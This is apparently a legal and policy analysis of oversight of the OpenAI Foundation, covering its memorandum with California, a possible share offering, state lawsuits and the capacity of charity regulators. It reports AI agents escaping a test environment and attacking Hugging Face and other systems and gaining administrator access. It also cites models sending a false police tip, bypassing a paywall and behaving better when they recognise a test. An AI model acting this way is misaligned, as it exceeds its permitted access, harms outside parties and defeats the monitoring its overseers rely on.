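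The Foundation made its first full-time hires in March 2026, nearly five months after the recapitalization. As of September it had no chief executive, and Not For Private Gain could find nobody on its staff who worked on overseeing the company. This may not breach paragraph 13. If the Foundation never asked for staff, the company has not refused a request, and the criticism would fall on the Foundation's directors, who agreed in paragraph 5 to act with care.

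OpenAI has also been slow to update its published safety rules to match the deal. Its Preparedness Framework, which explains how it decides whether a model is safe enough to release, dates from April 2025. OpenAI had committed to reviewing it at least once a year. In September 2026 the framework still described the company's old structure and did not mention that the Foundation's committee can stop a release. OpenAI had announced in August, after the Hugging Face attack, that it would revise the framework.

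Outsiders should learn more from the annual report. Paragraph 17 sets no date for the first report, but 28 October 2026 was one year after the recapitalization. OpenAI could perhaps argue that "annually" means once in each calendar year, which would give it until the end of December. Not For Private Gain calls for the report to explain what the safety committee knew before the Hugging Face attack, how OpenAI decides that something is a safety issue, and how many people and how much money the committee has.

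Even less is known about the meetings with California's office. Paragraph 18 entitled the office to at least six in the first year, but neither side has disclosed whether they took place. OpenAI only has to be "available", so it could have complied without attending any meetings if it wasn't invited to one. Bonta's office could settle this by publishing the dates, without revealing anything confidential.

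### What EyesOnOpenAI asked Bonta to do

On 6 May 2026, during the Musk trial, EyesOnOpenAI wrote to Bonta and asked him to revisit the deal. According to Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026), the coalition asked him to commission an independent valuation of the nonprofit's assets before any public offering and to examine whether the Foundation's board was independent enough to protect those assets. It cited text messages between Altman and two Microsoft executives, Satya Nadella and Kevin Scott, which it thought raised the question of whether Microsoft had hand-picked the board.

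Orson Aguilar, a member of the coalition, also claimed there was growing evidence that OpenAI had withheld important facts from Bonta during his review. This is potentially the most serious allegation in the letter, because Bonta's promise not to object depended on full disclosure. To support it, the coalition would need to identify a particular fact that OpenAI knew and Bonta did not. Evidence that executives thought about their own wealth is embarrassing but not enough by itself.

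Later in May the coalition sent a second letter, about Cerebras, asking Bonta to investigate the contract, compel OpenAI to produce documents about its leaders' interests, and find out whether OpenAI had kept details from his office. Russell quotes the coalition's argument that the shareholdings trigger section 5233 of the Corporations Code, California's strict rule on self-dealing.

The argument under section 5233 has two problems. Whether the section covers a Delaware charity is disputed, and it applies to transactions to which the charity itself is a party, but the company, not the Foundation, buys OpenAI's chips. The contract was also signed two months after the memorandum, so OpenAI probably did not hide it before signing the memorandum, unless the negotiations were already well advanced. The request for documents is much stronger. California can investigate a charity's relationships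 without first proving a violation, and the minutes would show whether Altman and D'Angelo stayed out of the decision.

By July, Bonta's office had answered a public records request from the coalition by confirming that it was investigating OpenAI, according to Bracy. She and Aguilar did not describe the investigation's subject. The House Oversight Committee opened an investigation into the conflicts in May, and the attorneys general of ten states asked the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of share offerings, to scrutinise Altman's dealings.

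### What a public offering would change

OpenAI announced on 8 June 2026 that it had filed confidentially with the SEC to sell shares to the public. It said it had "not decided on timing yet" and that some of its plans would be easier to carry out as a private company (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*). In August its finance chief, Sarah Friar, told employees that OpenAI would be a public company in 2027 or sooner. It was still private in early December 2026.

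A confidential filing lets the SEC's staff comment on a draft before investors see it. OpenAI would have to publish the filing at least 15 days before it began marketing the shares. The published filing might help outsiders check the memorandum more than the annual report does, because a company going public has to disclose its business with insiders, state which directors it considers independent, and file its most important contracts, which could include the safety committee's. The coalition has asked the SEC to delay the offering, or attach conditions to it, until OpenAI fully discloses the risks in its structure.

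A public offering would not by itself end the Foundation's control, because selling ordinary shares does not affect the Class N stock. Investors have accepted such terms before, buying shares with no votes when Snap went public in 2017. Paragraphs 15 and 16 of the memorandum would also matter more after an offering. Stock exchanges normally require a majority of independent directors, but they exempt companies in which one holder has most of the votes for the board. OpenAI would presumably qualify because of the Foundation's votes, leaving the memorandum as the main source of the requirement.

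The danger is that an offering might come with other changes, such as giving ordinary stockholders a vote on directors. That change would require the Foundation's approval and notice to California, but simply selling new ordinary shares apparently requires neither. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that the Class N powers and the safety committee's contract would both remain in force after an offering.

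New shares would shrink the Foundation's financial stake. In March 2026 OpenAI raised $122 billion, which valued it at $852 billion. If all of that money bought new shares, the Foundation's stake fell from 26% to about 22.3%. If new shares sold in the offering then made up 10% of the company, the Foundation would be left with about 20%.

A smaller stake would slightly weaken the Foundation's control of the board, because stockholders can remove a director by a two-thirds vote. The table shows how many of the other stockholders' votes it would take to remove a director over the Foundation's opposition, assuming one vote per share.

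| Foundation's stake | Support needed among other stockholders |
|---|---|
| 26%, at closing | 90% |
| 22.3%, after the March 2026 investment | 86% |
| 20%, after the example offering | 83% |
| None | 67% |

The Foundation's stake is still enormous. Its first tax return since the recapitalization values its equity at $140.2 billion at the end of 2025 and its rights to further shares at $26.8 billion, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). The second figure appears to be the value of the warrant, but it doesn't show how many shares the warrant covers.

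OpenAI has also reportedly proposed that AI companies each give the federal government 5% of their equity, which could cost the Foundation much more than dilution. At the March valuation, 5% of OpenAI was worth about $43 billion. If OpenAI issued new shares, all owners would share the cost, and the Foundation would lose about $9.5 billion. If the Foundation gave up its own shares, it would lose the whole $43 billion and other investors would lose nothing. By September, OpenAI had not said which it meant. Paragraph 6 requires the Foundation's directors to use its assets for its charitable purpose, so they would have trouble defending a transfer of its own shares.

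A listing would also make it easier for the Foundation to sell shares to fund grants. It gave away about $41 million in 2025, and had approved $1 billion over the eight months to December 2026, according to the Chinese technology site IT Home (2026). If it sold its whole equity stake, it would dispose of about 84% of the assets listed in its return. That would exceed the 75% threshold at which California's regulations require notice, if they apply to a Delaware charity.

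The Foundation's legal duties would stay the same, but its directors would see the financial cost of caution every day. If the safety committee halted a release and OpenAI's shares fell by 10%, the Foundation's $190 billion stake would lose $19 billion that day, or 19 times the grants the Foundation had approved in those eight months. The mission-only rule would not let the company's directors count that as a loss to a stockholder, but one of them could still argue that $19 billion would have cured diseases, which is part of the mission.

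## What did attorneys general do after OpenAI's models broke into outside systems?

In July 2026, AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models got out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Hundreds of agents took part, and the attack lasted about two and a half days. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it.

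Within four months, California sued OpenAI and Delaware subpoenaed it. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, based his lawsuit on consumer protection and nuisance law, which apply to any business. He did not use the charity law that gives his office its special authority over OpenAI, or the memorandum he had negotiated a year earlier.

### From a letter to a lawsuit

Attorneys general from 15 states first wrote to OpenAI, telling it to preserve evidence about the incident. A letter like this is only a warning, but a company that destroys records after receiving one can face serious penalties in a later lawsuit.

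By early September Bonta had opened a formal investigation. He said his office had been "engaged with this incident since the start", according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which relayed a Politico report. He also said he was watching whether the rest of the industry obeyed the state's consumer protection, antitrust, data security, privacy and civil rights laws. He did not mention charity law, but it would not apply to most of those companies.

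OpenAI announced on 25 September that it had paused the training of its most capable models. Bonta served an investigative subpoena on 30 September, and the pause ended the next day, according to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026). *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), from the California Attorney General's Office, described an inquiry into "incidents" in the plural, so by then the office was looking beyond Hugging Face.

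On 2 November, Baker (2026) reported in *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* that Delaware Attorney General Kathy Jennings's department had followed with its own subpoena. Jennings could have issued it under the state's general subpoena statute, without using her authority over charities.

Bonta filed his lawsuit in San Francisco Superior Court on Monday 16 November. *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* (Katz, 2026) and other news reports confirmed the filing that day. The California Attorney General's Office's press release, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), is dated the day before, probably because staff prepared the page in advance.

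### What California alleges

In the complaint, the California Attorney General accuses OpenAI of misleading and endangering the public. The defendants are the OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI Group and "Does 1-100", placeholders that let the state add other people or companies later.

The accusation of misleading the public concerns OpenAI's assurance that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight. Bonta alleges that OpenAI ran the tests in an environment it knew to be flawed, and that for weeks before the attack it missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped. According to Headwaters Wire, he also alleges that OpenAI lacked the continuous monitoring called for in its own Preparedness Framework.

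Bonta also objects that OpenAI removes safeguards from its models while experimenting with them. This objection is weaker on its own, because developers have to test a model without some of its protections to learn how dangerous it could be. But those tests require an environment that can contain the model, and OpenAI's evidently could not.

Bonta lists other incidents to show that the danger continues. OpenAI's agents allegedly attacked code databases, public information websites and foreign government databases that held health records. They also broke into OpenAI's own infrastructure and gained administrator-level access to critical systems. He says OpenAI "recently admitted" to his office that it had lost control of its agents over 80 times during testing, though his press release put the figure at "at least 80".

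If OpenAI supplied that number, the company will find it hard to dispute. But losing control could mean anything from an agent opening an off-limits website to a break-in at another company. Without a breakdown, nobody outside OpenAI can tell how many of the other incidents resembled the Hugging Face attack.

Bonta says OpenAI refused to provide that breakdown. He accuses it of having "thwarted" his investigation by answering subpoenas with public information, its own blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) centres its account of the case on this accusation. The accusation does not appear to be a separate legal claim, since the only statutes on the complaint's cover concern unfair competition and nuisance. But it may help explain why Bonta sued just 47 days after serving the September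 subpoena, since a lawsuit lets the state demand documents and question witnesses under a judge's supervision.

### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. In the statement, quoted in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026), he said the company took misalignment seriously and had engaged "constructively" with Bonta's office, which is hard to reconcile with the charge of obstruction. *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public* (Wells, 2026) reports that OpenAI also said it had improved safety since the summer. *California Sues OpenAI Over 81 Hidden AI Agent Incidents* (Mills, 2026) reports that OpenAI announced on the day Bonta sued that four independent evaluators would monitor its systems during pre-release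 testing.

Pusateri was right that other developers have had similar incidents. In a separate lawsuit against five AI companies, Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites news reports that Anthropic's models sent a false tip to Philadelphia police and got around a paywall to reach Georgia's vote-count data. OpenAI can fairly ask why California has sued only one company. But the comparison would not help it much against the deception claim, which depends on whether OpenAI's own assurances were true. It might help more against the nuisance claim, where a judge may ask whether OpenAI took the precautions a reasonable developer would have taken.

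Bonta told reporters that he rejected "the notion that we can pass off the blame to machines". On 22 November he repeated in his newsletter that OpenAI had "disregarded red flags", according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). A defendant in California normally has 30 days to respond in court after receiving a complaint, so OpenAI's response was not due before mid-December. Until a judge rules, the complaint is one side's account of what happened.

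### Why not charity law?

Bonta has said publicly what he thinks OpenAI did wrong, but not why he chose these laws, so any explanation of the choice is an inference. The opening pages of his complaint mention neither the memorandum nor the Safety and Security Committee (SSC). They describe OpenAI as "a leading artificial intelligence business" and treat its duties as the same as any other company's.

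The table compares the laws available to California. The memorandum has its own column because the state could enforce it as an agreement without proving a wider breach of charity law.

| | Charity law | The memorandum | Unfair competition law | Public nuisance law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the state must prove | The directors breached their duties, or someone misused charitable assets | OpenAI broke a particular commitment | A business practice was unlawful, unfair or likely to mislead people | A substantial and unreasonable interference with a right the public shares |
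| Fines | Modest, and mostly for reporting and fundraising offences | None | Up to $2,500 per violation | None sought |
| Main court orders | Repayment, removal of directors, redirection of assets | An order to keep the commitment | An injunction, and the return of money gained unlawfully | An order to end the danger, or pay to end it |
| Who else can sue | Delaware under its own law; fellow directors and relators | Nobody | Some local prosecutors, and private plaintiffs who lost money or property | Some local officials, and people with a special injury |
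| Does it reach a developer with no charity? | No | No | Yes | Yes |

The main reason is probably that a charity case would be harder to prove. Bonta would have to show that the Foundation's directors had failed in their duties, but engineers and managers at the company seem to have made most of the alleged mistakes. The directors may never have heard about the flaws in the test environment, and courts defer to directors' honest decisions. Under the unfair competition law, the state does not have to show that a particular director was at fault or that OpenAI meant to deceive anyone. A statement can break the law if it was likely to mislead members of the public.

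The memorandum also fits the incident badly. Its rule that only the mission counts in safety decisions binds the company's directors, so Bonta would need evidence that they had put money first. Its clearest power to halt a model applies to releases, but OpenAI had not released the models that attacked Hugging Face. The memorandum fits the obstruction charge better. In paragraph 18, OpenAI promised to give California "timely information" about its operations, and it may have broken that promise if it answered questions with its own blog posts. But a judge enforcing the promise would probably order OpenAI to hand over the information, while Bonta also wants to change how OpenAI tests models.

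Bonta's choice also avoids the unresolved question of whether Delaware or California law defines the duties of the Foundation's directors. California's consumer law applies to a company that misleads Californians even if it is incorporated in Delaware.

The California Attorney General may also have chosen not to sue under the memorandum to avoid embarrassment. When OpenAI's restructuring closed in October 2025, he said the concessions he had won ensured that "safety will be prioritized". Thirteen months later, he blamed the attack on a culture that put growth ahead of safety. If he had sued under the memorandum, OpenAI's critics would have asked why he had thought its terms were strong enough. There is no direct evidence that this influenced him, and the difficulties of proof alone would explain his choice.

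### How large could the penalties be?

The state is seeking $2,500 per violation from each defendant, so the total penalty depends mostly on what the court counts as a violation. The agents took roughly 17,600 hostile actions during the attack, according to Headwaters Wire's summary of the complaint. The table applies the maximum penalty to both defendants under three ways of counting violations.

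| What counts as one violation | Number | Maximum penalty, both defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Each loss of control | 80 | $400,000 |
| Each hostile action in the Hugging Face attack | 17,600 | $88 million |
| Each Californian misled about safety, if there were a million | 1,000,000 | $5 billion |

The last row is more realistic than it may look. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants. The trial judge had counted hundreds of thousands of violations. But judges can set the penalty for each violation well below the maximum. The state would also have to show how widely OpenAI's statements about testing had circulated, and few ordinary ChatGPT users have read how the company isolates its experimental models.

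A fine under the unfair competition law goes to the government, even when a charity bears part of it. In the $88 million example, the Foundation's half would be $44 million, slightly more than it gave away in 2025, and Bonta would be taking it from the charity whose beneficiaries he represents. Charity law mostly avoids this problem because when directors repay a charity for their misconduct, the money goes back to the charity's purpose.

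He could reduce the problem by collecting mainly from the company. He is also asking for disgorgement, which would make OpenAI give up money it gained by breaking the law. The amount might be hard to calculate for tests that brought in no sales, unless the state could show that skipping precautions saved money or brought products to market sooner.

### What could a judge order?

An injunction would probably matter more than a fine to a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars. A judge could require OpenAI to isolate its tests better, monitor them continuously and report escapes to the state. In this lawsuit, Bonta can ask for an order that binds the company directly, whereas under charity law he would mainly ask the court to act on the Foundation's board and rely on the board to change what the company's engineers do.

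The nuisance claim is harder to predict. A public nuisance was traditionally something that interfered with a right everyone shared, such as a blocked road or a polluted river. States have since brought nuisance claims against companies over their products, with mixed results. In 2017 a California appeals court held three companies liable for promoting lead paint for use inside homes, and they later agreed to pay $305 million towards removing it. But in 2021 Oklahoma's supreme court threw out a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson over opioids because it thought the state had stretched nuisance law too far.

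Bonta's theory resembles the older cases in that OpenAI's agents allegedly intruded on other people's systems, much as factory smoke drifts over neighbouring land. Opioid makers, by contrast, sold a lawful product that other people prescribed and used. But abatement is meant to end a continuing danger, and OpenAI will say that the attack ended in July and that it has since improved its safeguards. The other losses of control are important to Bonta's case because they suggest that fixing one test environment would not remove the danger. Mills thought this was the first time a state had used public nuisance law over the behaviour of AI agents in internal testing, so neither side has a close precedent.

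Neither claim gives Bonta a ready way to change who oversees OpenAI. A judge who finds that the company misled the public can order it to stop and to test more safely, but would not ordinarily remove a Foundation director or stop the Foundation from giving up its Class N stock. Bonta would need charity law or the memorandum to seek those orders. He reserved his rights when he signed the memorandum, so he could add such claims to the lawsuit. He might also raise them under the unfair competition law itself, which lets a plaintiff treat a breach of another law as an "unlawful" business practice. Saving them for a second lawsuit would be riskier, since courts discourage plaintiffs from splitting one dispute into several cases.

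### Why sue the Foundation?

Bonta sued the Foundation as well as the company, which runs the tests. An order against both would bind the body that can replace the company's directors. But a parent organisation is not normally liable for its subsidiary's actions just because it controls the subsidiary, so the state will probably have to show that the Foundation took part in the wrongdoing or made misleading statements of its own.

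The SSC is the most obvious link between the Foundation and the tests. If its minutes show that members let testing continue after hearing in June that agents were getting out of the test environment, that would connect the Foundation to the attack and might support a charity case against those members for ignoring a serious warning. If managers never told the committee, the Foundation would have a better defence, but California would have reason to doubt that the memorandum's safety provisions were working.

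The Foundation can ask the judge to dismiss it from the case on the ground that it does not run OpenAI's tests. That argument would be awkward because the Foundation told two states that it would control the company and that its committee would oversee safety. Its chair, Bret Taylor, has already testified that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". Arguing that testing was the company's business would weaken the Foundation's claim to be a check on the company.

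### Laws that reach every developer

An attorney general with no authority over OpenAI's charity can still sue the company, as Florida's James Uthmeier did on 1 June 2026, before the Hugging Face attack. His case concerns harm to people who use ChatGPT, especially children. He relied on the state's consumer protection statute and public nuisance law, much as Bonta later did, and also sued Sam Altman personally.

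Uthmeier's ten counts also include negligence and fraudulent misrepresentation, and he named five OpenAI entities, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). Florida's maximum penalty is $10,000 per violation, four times California's, but the state must show that the violation was wilful. OpenClassActions' *Florida Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT* says a violation is wilful if the defendant knew, or should have known, that its conduct was unfair or deceptive. Uthmeier had also opened a criminal investigation in April, accusing OpenAI of facilitating a mass shooting at Florida State University, according to ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*.

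On 14 October eight more states sued OpenAI: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes how they shared lawyers and long passages of text but filed in their own courts. The states mainly claim that OpenAI promised safety, particularly to parents, while selling a harmful product. They also cite OpenAI's admissions about the Hugging Face attack. Iowa brought a separate count over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents, a month before California sued.

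The eight states still drew on OpenAI's charitable origins, accusing the company of putting up a façade of safety, partly through a nonprofit status that they say it has largely abandoned. That status gives Delaware and California a reason to supervise OpenAI's board under charity law, but any state can treat it as a sales claim under consumer law and ask whether it misled customers. The argument has an obvious weakness because the nonprofit still controls the company, but the eight states can make it without deciding who should sit on the Foundation's board.

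An inquiry by 42 states, some of which have also sued, relies on the same kind of general authority. At most two of the 42, Delaware and California, supervise the Foundation's directors under charity law. Most of the others have residents who use ChatGPT, which is usually enough for a consumer protection case.

The same laws would also work against a company that isn't controlled by a charity. In November, Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen and two other nonprofits sued several companies under California's unfair competition law, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX. One of their lawyers is Tyler Whitmer of Not For Private Gain. According to Mills, the nonprofits want a court to freeze the training and deployment of models, a much broader demand than Bonta's. They cannot collect civil penalties, which California reserves for public prosecutors, and as private plaintiffs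 they must show that they lost money or property. But the unfair competition law may at least allow them to sue, while under charity law they ordinarily could not unless Bonta let them sue in his name.

### Would federal limits on state AI laws reach charity law?

Congress can override state law, and some of its members want to stop states from regulating AI separately. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI rules from a budget bill. That December, President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an order cannot cancel a state law by itself. Barmann noted that a comprehensive AI bill was still before Congress when Bonta sued.

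Federal limits of this kind would probably not affect ordinary charity law. Rules against self-dealing by a charity's directors apply in the same way to a museum and an AI developer, and they do not govern how models are built. The 2025 moratorium would have exempted general laws that treated AI like comparable technology. That exemption might also have covered a consumer protection suit, but this would have been more open to dispute in court, because an injunction on how OpenAI tests its models closely resembles AI regulation.

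California's AI safety statute, SB 53, is much more vulnerable to being overridden by Congress. It took effect in January 2026 and lets the attorney general seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer, including for failing to follow its own published safety framework. That is 400 times the maximum Bonta is seeking per violation, yet the cover of his complaint does not cite SB 53. He may have preferred less vulnerable laws. SB 53 also concentrates on catastrophic risks, and a judge might decide that the attack on Hugging Face was not serious enough to count as one.

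The memorandum is somewhere in between. Its provisions on who appoints the company's directors are ordinary corporate governance, but the SSC's power to halt a release concerns AI models directly, and OpenAI could argue that a federal law had displaced that part. California's best answer might be a 1995 case about American Airlines' changes to its frequent-flyer programme. The US Supreme Court held that federal deregulation blocked passengers from suing under a state consumer fraud statute, but let them sue for breach of contract because the airline had made its promises to them voluntarily. If a court applied the same reasoning, a federal law that ended Bonta's consumer case might leave the memorandum enforceable. OpenAI would reply that its promises were closer to regulation than to an airline's offer to its customers, because it had made them to a state official who could have sued to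 stop its restructuring.

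## Do attorneys general have the staff, knowledge and incentives for this job?

California's lawsuit against OpenAI will probably occupy a team of state lawyers for years, with deadlines set by a judge. Supervising the OpenAI Foundation has no such deadlines, but someone has to read its reports every year, notice what is missing and ask about it, even when OpenAI is not in the news. Most state charity offices are too small to do much of this for any one charity. The larger ones have more lawyers, but a lawyer can't easily tell whether a safety committee made a reasonable decision. Attorneys general are also usually elected, so they may have less incentive to do this work when it attracts little attention.

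### How many people supervise charities?

*State Regulation and Enforcement in the Charitable Sector* (Lott, Boris and colleagues, 2016) gives the first systematic count of state staff who oversee charities. The Urban Institute, a Washington research organisation, and Columbia Law School surveyed 61 state and territorial offices in 2013 and 2014, and 92% responded. The 48 jurisdictions that reported staff numbers had about 355 lawyers and other employees overseeing charities. The country had close to a million public charities at the time, or roughly 2,700 for each employee.

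Staffing was very uneven. Of 41 attorney general offices, 16 had less than one full-time post for charities, and only seven had ten or more. In a small office, the person responsible for charities often spends much of the week on consumer fraud. More than half of the offices said their staff had neither grown nor shrunk since the 2008 recession, despite years of budget cuts. Lott and colleagues remarked that most offices had so few people that the numbers "could not have gotten much lower".

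The survey is more than a decade old, and it does not show where California or Delaware stood because the researchers promised the offices anonymity. California has one of the larger operations. The California Attorney General's 2024 presentation *Attorney General’s Supervision of Charities, Charitable Trusts, and Professional Fundraisers* lists 109,287 registered charities. A registry in Sacramento handles their paperwork, while lawyers and auditors in Los Angeles and San Francisco investigate and sue. The registry had more than 50 staff in 2017, according to Nonprofit Law Blog's notes on a talk by Elizabeth Kim, a supervising deputy attorney general.

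If the registry still has about 50 people, each is responsible for an average of about 2,200 charities. The registry processed 139,071 annual renewals in the two years to 2024, or about six per employee every working day. It also sent 78,175 notices to charities that had fallen behind. Much of this work is clerical. Staff return a form if the cheque is unsigned or if the charity skipped the question about contracts with its own directors, but a false answer is much harder to spot. The office generally takes filings in the order they arrive, so a charity worth $167 billion gets no priority over a small one.

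OpenAI gets more attention than the average suggests. Attorney General Rob Bonta's office investigated the restructuring for about a year and a half, and it can borrow lawyers from its consumer protection and antitrust teams, as most offices do for charity cases. That attention may not last once a deal closes or a lawsuit ends.

Delaware has no general register of charities, so the number that Attorney General Kathy Jennings supervises is uncertain. She assigned the OpenAI talks to her director of fraud and consumer protection and brought in outside lawyers and bankers, which suggests that she had no large charity bureau. Consumer protection divisions commonly oversee charities, as they did in 14 of the jurisdictions that the survey covered.

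More staff would not fix everything. Pennsylvania's attorney general doubled the number of lawyers in the charitable trusts section in the three years before November 2000. Less than two years later the office stopped the Hershey sale, but it still let the Hershey trustees ignore the term limits they had accepted in 1994. The office had also failed to catch the Foundation for New Era Philanthropy, which promised to double charities' money and collapsed in 1995. *Whose Public?*, a 2004 law review article by Brody, reports that state legislative investigators blamed the office's deference to New Era's charismatic, well-connected founder more than a shortage of staff. OpenAI's leaders are at least as well connected as he was, so an attorney general might defer to them too.

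### What would the office need to understand?

A decision by OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) to let the company release a model is much harder to check than a museum's sale of a painting for too little, which an auctioneer can explain to a judge in an afternoon. Suppose the committee's minutes record that a new model refused to help with a cyberattack in 98 of 100 tests. If each attempt has an independent 2% chance of getting through, someone who tries 100 times has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once. The result also means little unless the testers tried as hard as a real attacker would, and some models behave better when they recognise a test. A lawyer who doesn't know these things won't think to ask the committee about them.

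The office can avoid some of this work because, under charity law, courts look mainly at how directors reached a decision. State lawyers are good at finding an undisclosed shareholding or an alarming email that nobody answered. But they would need technical help to show that any competent committee would have noticed the flaws in a 60-page safety report.

In medical cases, courts rely on other doctors to say what a careful doctor would have done. Developers of advanced AI have few settled practices for an expert to describe, and many of the people who know the subject best work for a developer or own shares in one.

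When Lott and colleagues surveyed charity offices, the offices were not training their staff for work like overseeing AI developers. Three-quarters provided some legal training, and 55% provided training in technology such as databases, internet research and social media. The researchers thought small offices would struggle to develop expertise even in charity law.

Outside experts can fill part of the gap, but California's memorandum requires the Foundation to pay for them only when it proposes a major transaction, not when OpenAI releases a model. The company does not have to notify either state before a release, so the attorneys general may learn of it only when the public does. California can recover its experts' costs if it later sues under charity law and wins, but by then the model will have been in use for months.

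The attorney general's office also needs someone who knows what to ask outside experts. Senior OpenAI staff must be available to Bonta's office every quarter, and those meetings would be much more useful if someone there could follow a technical answer and press for what it left out. One or two permanent engineers might be enough. They would be expensive by the standards of charity regulation, since California's highest registration fee, $1,200 a year, would cover about one day's work by an engineer who earns $300,000. The Foundation could easily pay for them. Banks already fund one of their main federal regulators through fees, and critics worry that this makes the regulator too friendly to them. The risk seems tolerable here if the attorney general chooses the engineers and the Foundation cannot refuse to pay.

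### Brody's argument about local interests

Even an office with plenty of engineers might use them for the wrong purpose. Evelyn Brody, a law professor at Chicago-Kent, argued that state officials tend to confuse the people a charity's founders chose to serve with the constituents of an attorney general, a legislature or a judge.

She called the confusion parochialism and thought it arose naturally. States justify tax exemptions for charities partly on the ground that charities relieve government of some of its work, which makes a charity's money look a little like the state's. Many donors also give locally. An attorney general may then assume that everything the charity owns belongs in the community where it began, even investments unconnected with the place. A board that decides to sell or move can look disloyal to the official even if it is serving the charity's purpose well.

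The Hershey sale, which Fisher opposed while running for governor, was her leading example. She had others:

- In Illinois, the Terra Foundation for the Arts dropped the idea of moving to Washington after the attorney general took action. It agreed to close its museum and lend its major works to the Art Institute of Chicago.
- New York's legislature let the nonprofit insurer Empire Blue Cross become a for-profit company on condition that 95% of the proceeds went to the state.
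- Oklahoma dropped criminal charges against the telephone company MCI, which had falsified its accounts, after MCI promised to cooperate and to create 1,600 jobs in the state. MCI was not a charity, but the bargain shows how easily local jobs can enter a case about something else.

Brody also thought that attorneys general who want to be reelected or become governor have reason to avoid investigating respectable trustees with powerful friends, and to rush into popular fights over what are really business decisions.

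She admitted that she could not say how often parochialism affects the outcome, because she picked famous cases and most charity investigations end in settlements that outsiders never hear about. That secrecy also makes it hard to show that parochialism rarely affects the outcome.

### California's jobs and Delaware's fees

Her argument closely fits parts of OpenAI's agreement with California. The memorandum opens with paragraphs about OpenAI's jobs and taxes in the state, and OpenAI's first promise in it is to stay there. Kim's 2017 talk suggests that this focus on the state predates the agreement. According to Nonprofit Law Blog's notes on the talk, the office protects charitable assets "because they benefit all Californians". That reason makes sense for a food bank in Fresno, but OpenAI is meant to benefit all of humanity, and only about one in 200 people live in California or Delaware.

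The promise to stay in the state may have an innocent explanation, since an attorney general can supervise a company more easily if it stays. The document's opening paragraphs impose no duties, and its safety terms take up far more space than the headquarters does. The final terms closely resemble Delaware's and show no sign that Bonta gave up anything important in exchange for the promise.

The US Constitution sets some limits on local favouritism. In 1997 the Supreme Court struck down a Maine law that denied a full tax exemption to charitable summer camps serving mainly children from other states. But a challenge to a promise like OpenAI's seems unlikely, because the company agreed to it and, as Brody pointed out, private people rarely have standing to complain that an attorney general has gone too far.

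The larger risk is that the states' financial interests could influence future decisions. California taxes capital gains as ordinary income, at rates of up to 13.3%. If OpenAI's employees in the state made $20 billion by selling shares after a public offering, California could collect up to $2.7 billion. It would collect less if the share price had fallen because OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee had just halted an important model. Delaware has little stake in where the engineers live, but it raises more than a quarter of its general revenue from companies that incorporate there. After a Delaware judge cancelled Elon Musk's pay package in 2024, Tesla moved its incorporation to Texas, and Delaware has worried about further departures since.

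The table shows which way each state's finances would probably pull on four decisions, compared with OpenAI's mission.

| Decision | California's finances | Delaware's finances | The mission |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI moves its headquarters to Texas | Strongly against | Neutral | Mostly neutral, unless supervision suffers |
| OpenAI reincorporates in Texas | Mostly neutral | Against | Depends on whether Texas would supervise the charity |
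| The SSC delays a major model for six months | Against | Mostly neutral | Depends on how dangerous the model is |
| The Foundation gives up control and the share price jumps | In favour | Mostly neutral | Probably against |

California Attorney General Rob Bonta praised OpenAI's decision to stay in California as a benefit of the deal, so his office does not ignore the state's economy. But an attorney general does not write the state's budget and may never think about the deal in budgetary terms.

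### Do elections and a second state help?

Supporters of electing attorneys general can reply that someone has to supervise the official, and that supervision by voters is better than none. An attorney general who let a charity's directors take billions of dollars from it would give the next opponent a strong campaign issue. Appointing the official would not remove the influence of local interests either, because the governor who made the appointment would also care about jobs and taxes.

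The attorneys general who negotiated with OpenAI in 2025, Bonta in California and Jennings in Delaware, both won re-election on 3 November 2026, so they will be responsible for enforcing the terms. That should help, because they know what OpenAI told them. Bonta beat his Republican opponent, Michael Gates, by 63.6% to 36.4% in a partial count on election night (Daily Bruin, *Rob Bonta wins another term as California attorney general*, 2026). Jennings was seeking a third four-year term (WHYY, *Delaware election 2026*, 2026). She won the Democratic nomination in September (Bouthier, *Jennings easily wins Democratic primary for Attorney General*, 2026), and Democrats then won every statewide office (Baker, *Democrats sweep statewide elected seats; Republicans search for answers*, 2026).

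The election results probably did not reflect voters' views on how either attorney general had handled OpenAI. Bonta campaigned on resisting the Trump administration, which he had sued more than 50 times, while Gates promised more support for local government and police. A voter who disliked the OpenAI deal but wanted those lawsuits to continue could not express both opinions with one vote. The Delaware Department of Elections' *Results* (2026) lists 810,407 registered voters, about one for every 10,000 people on Earth. Most of them were presumably thinking about crime or housing.

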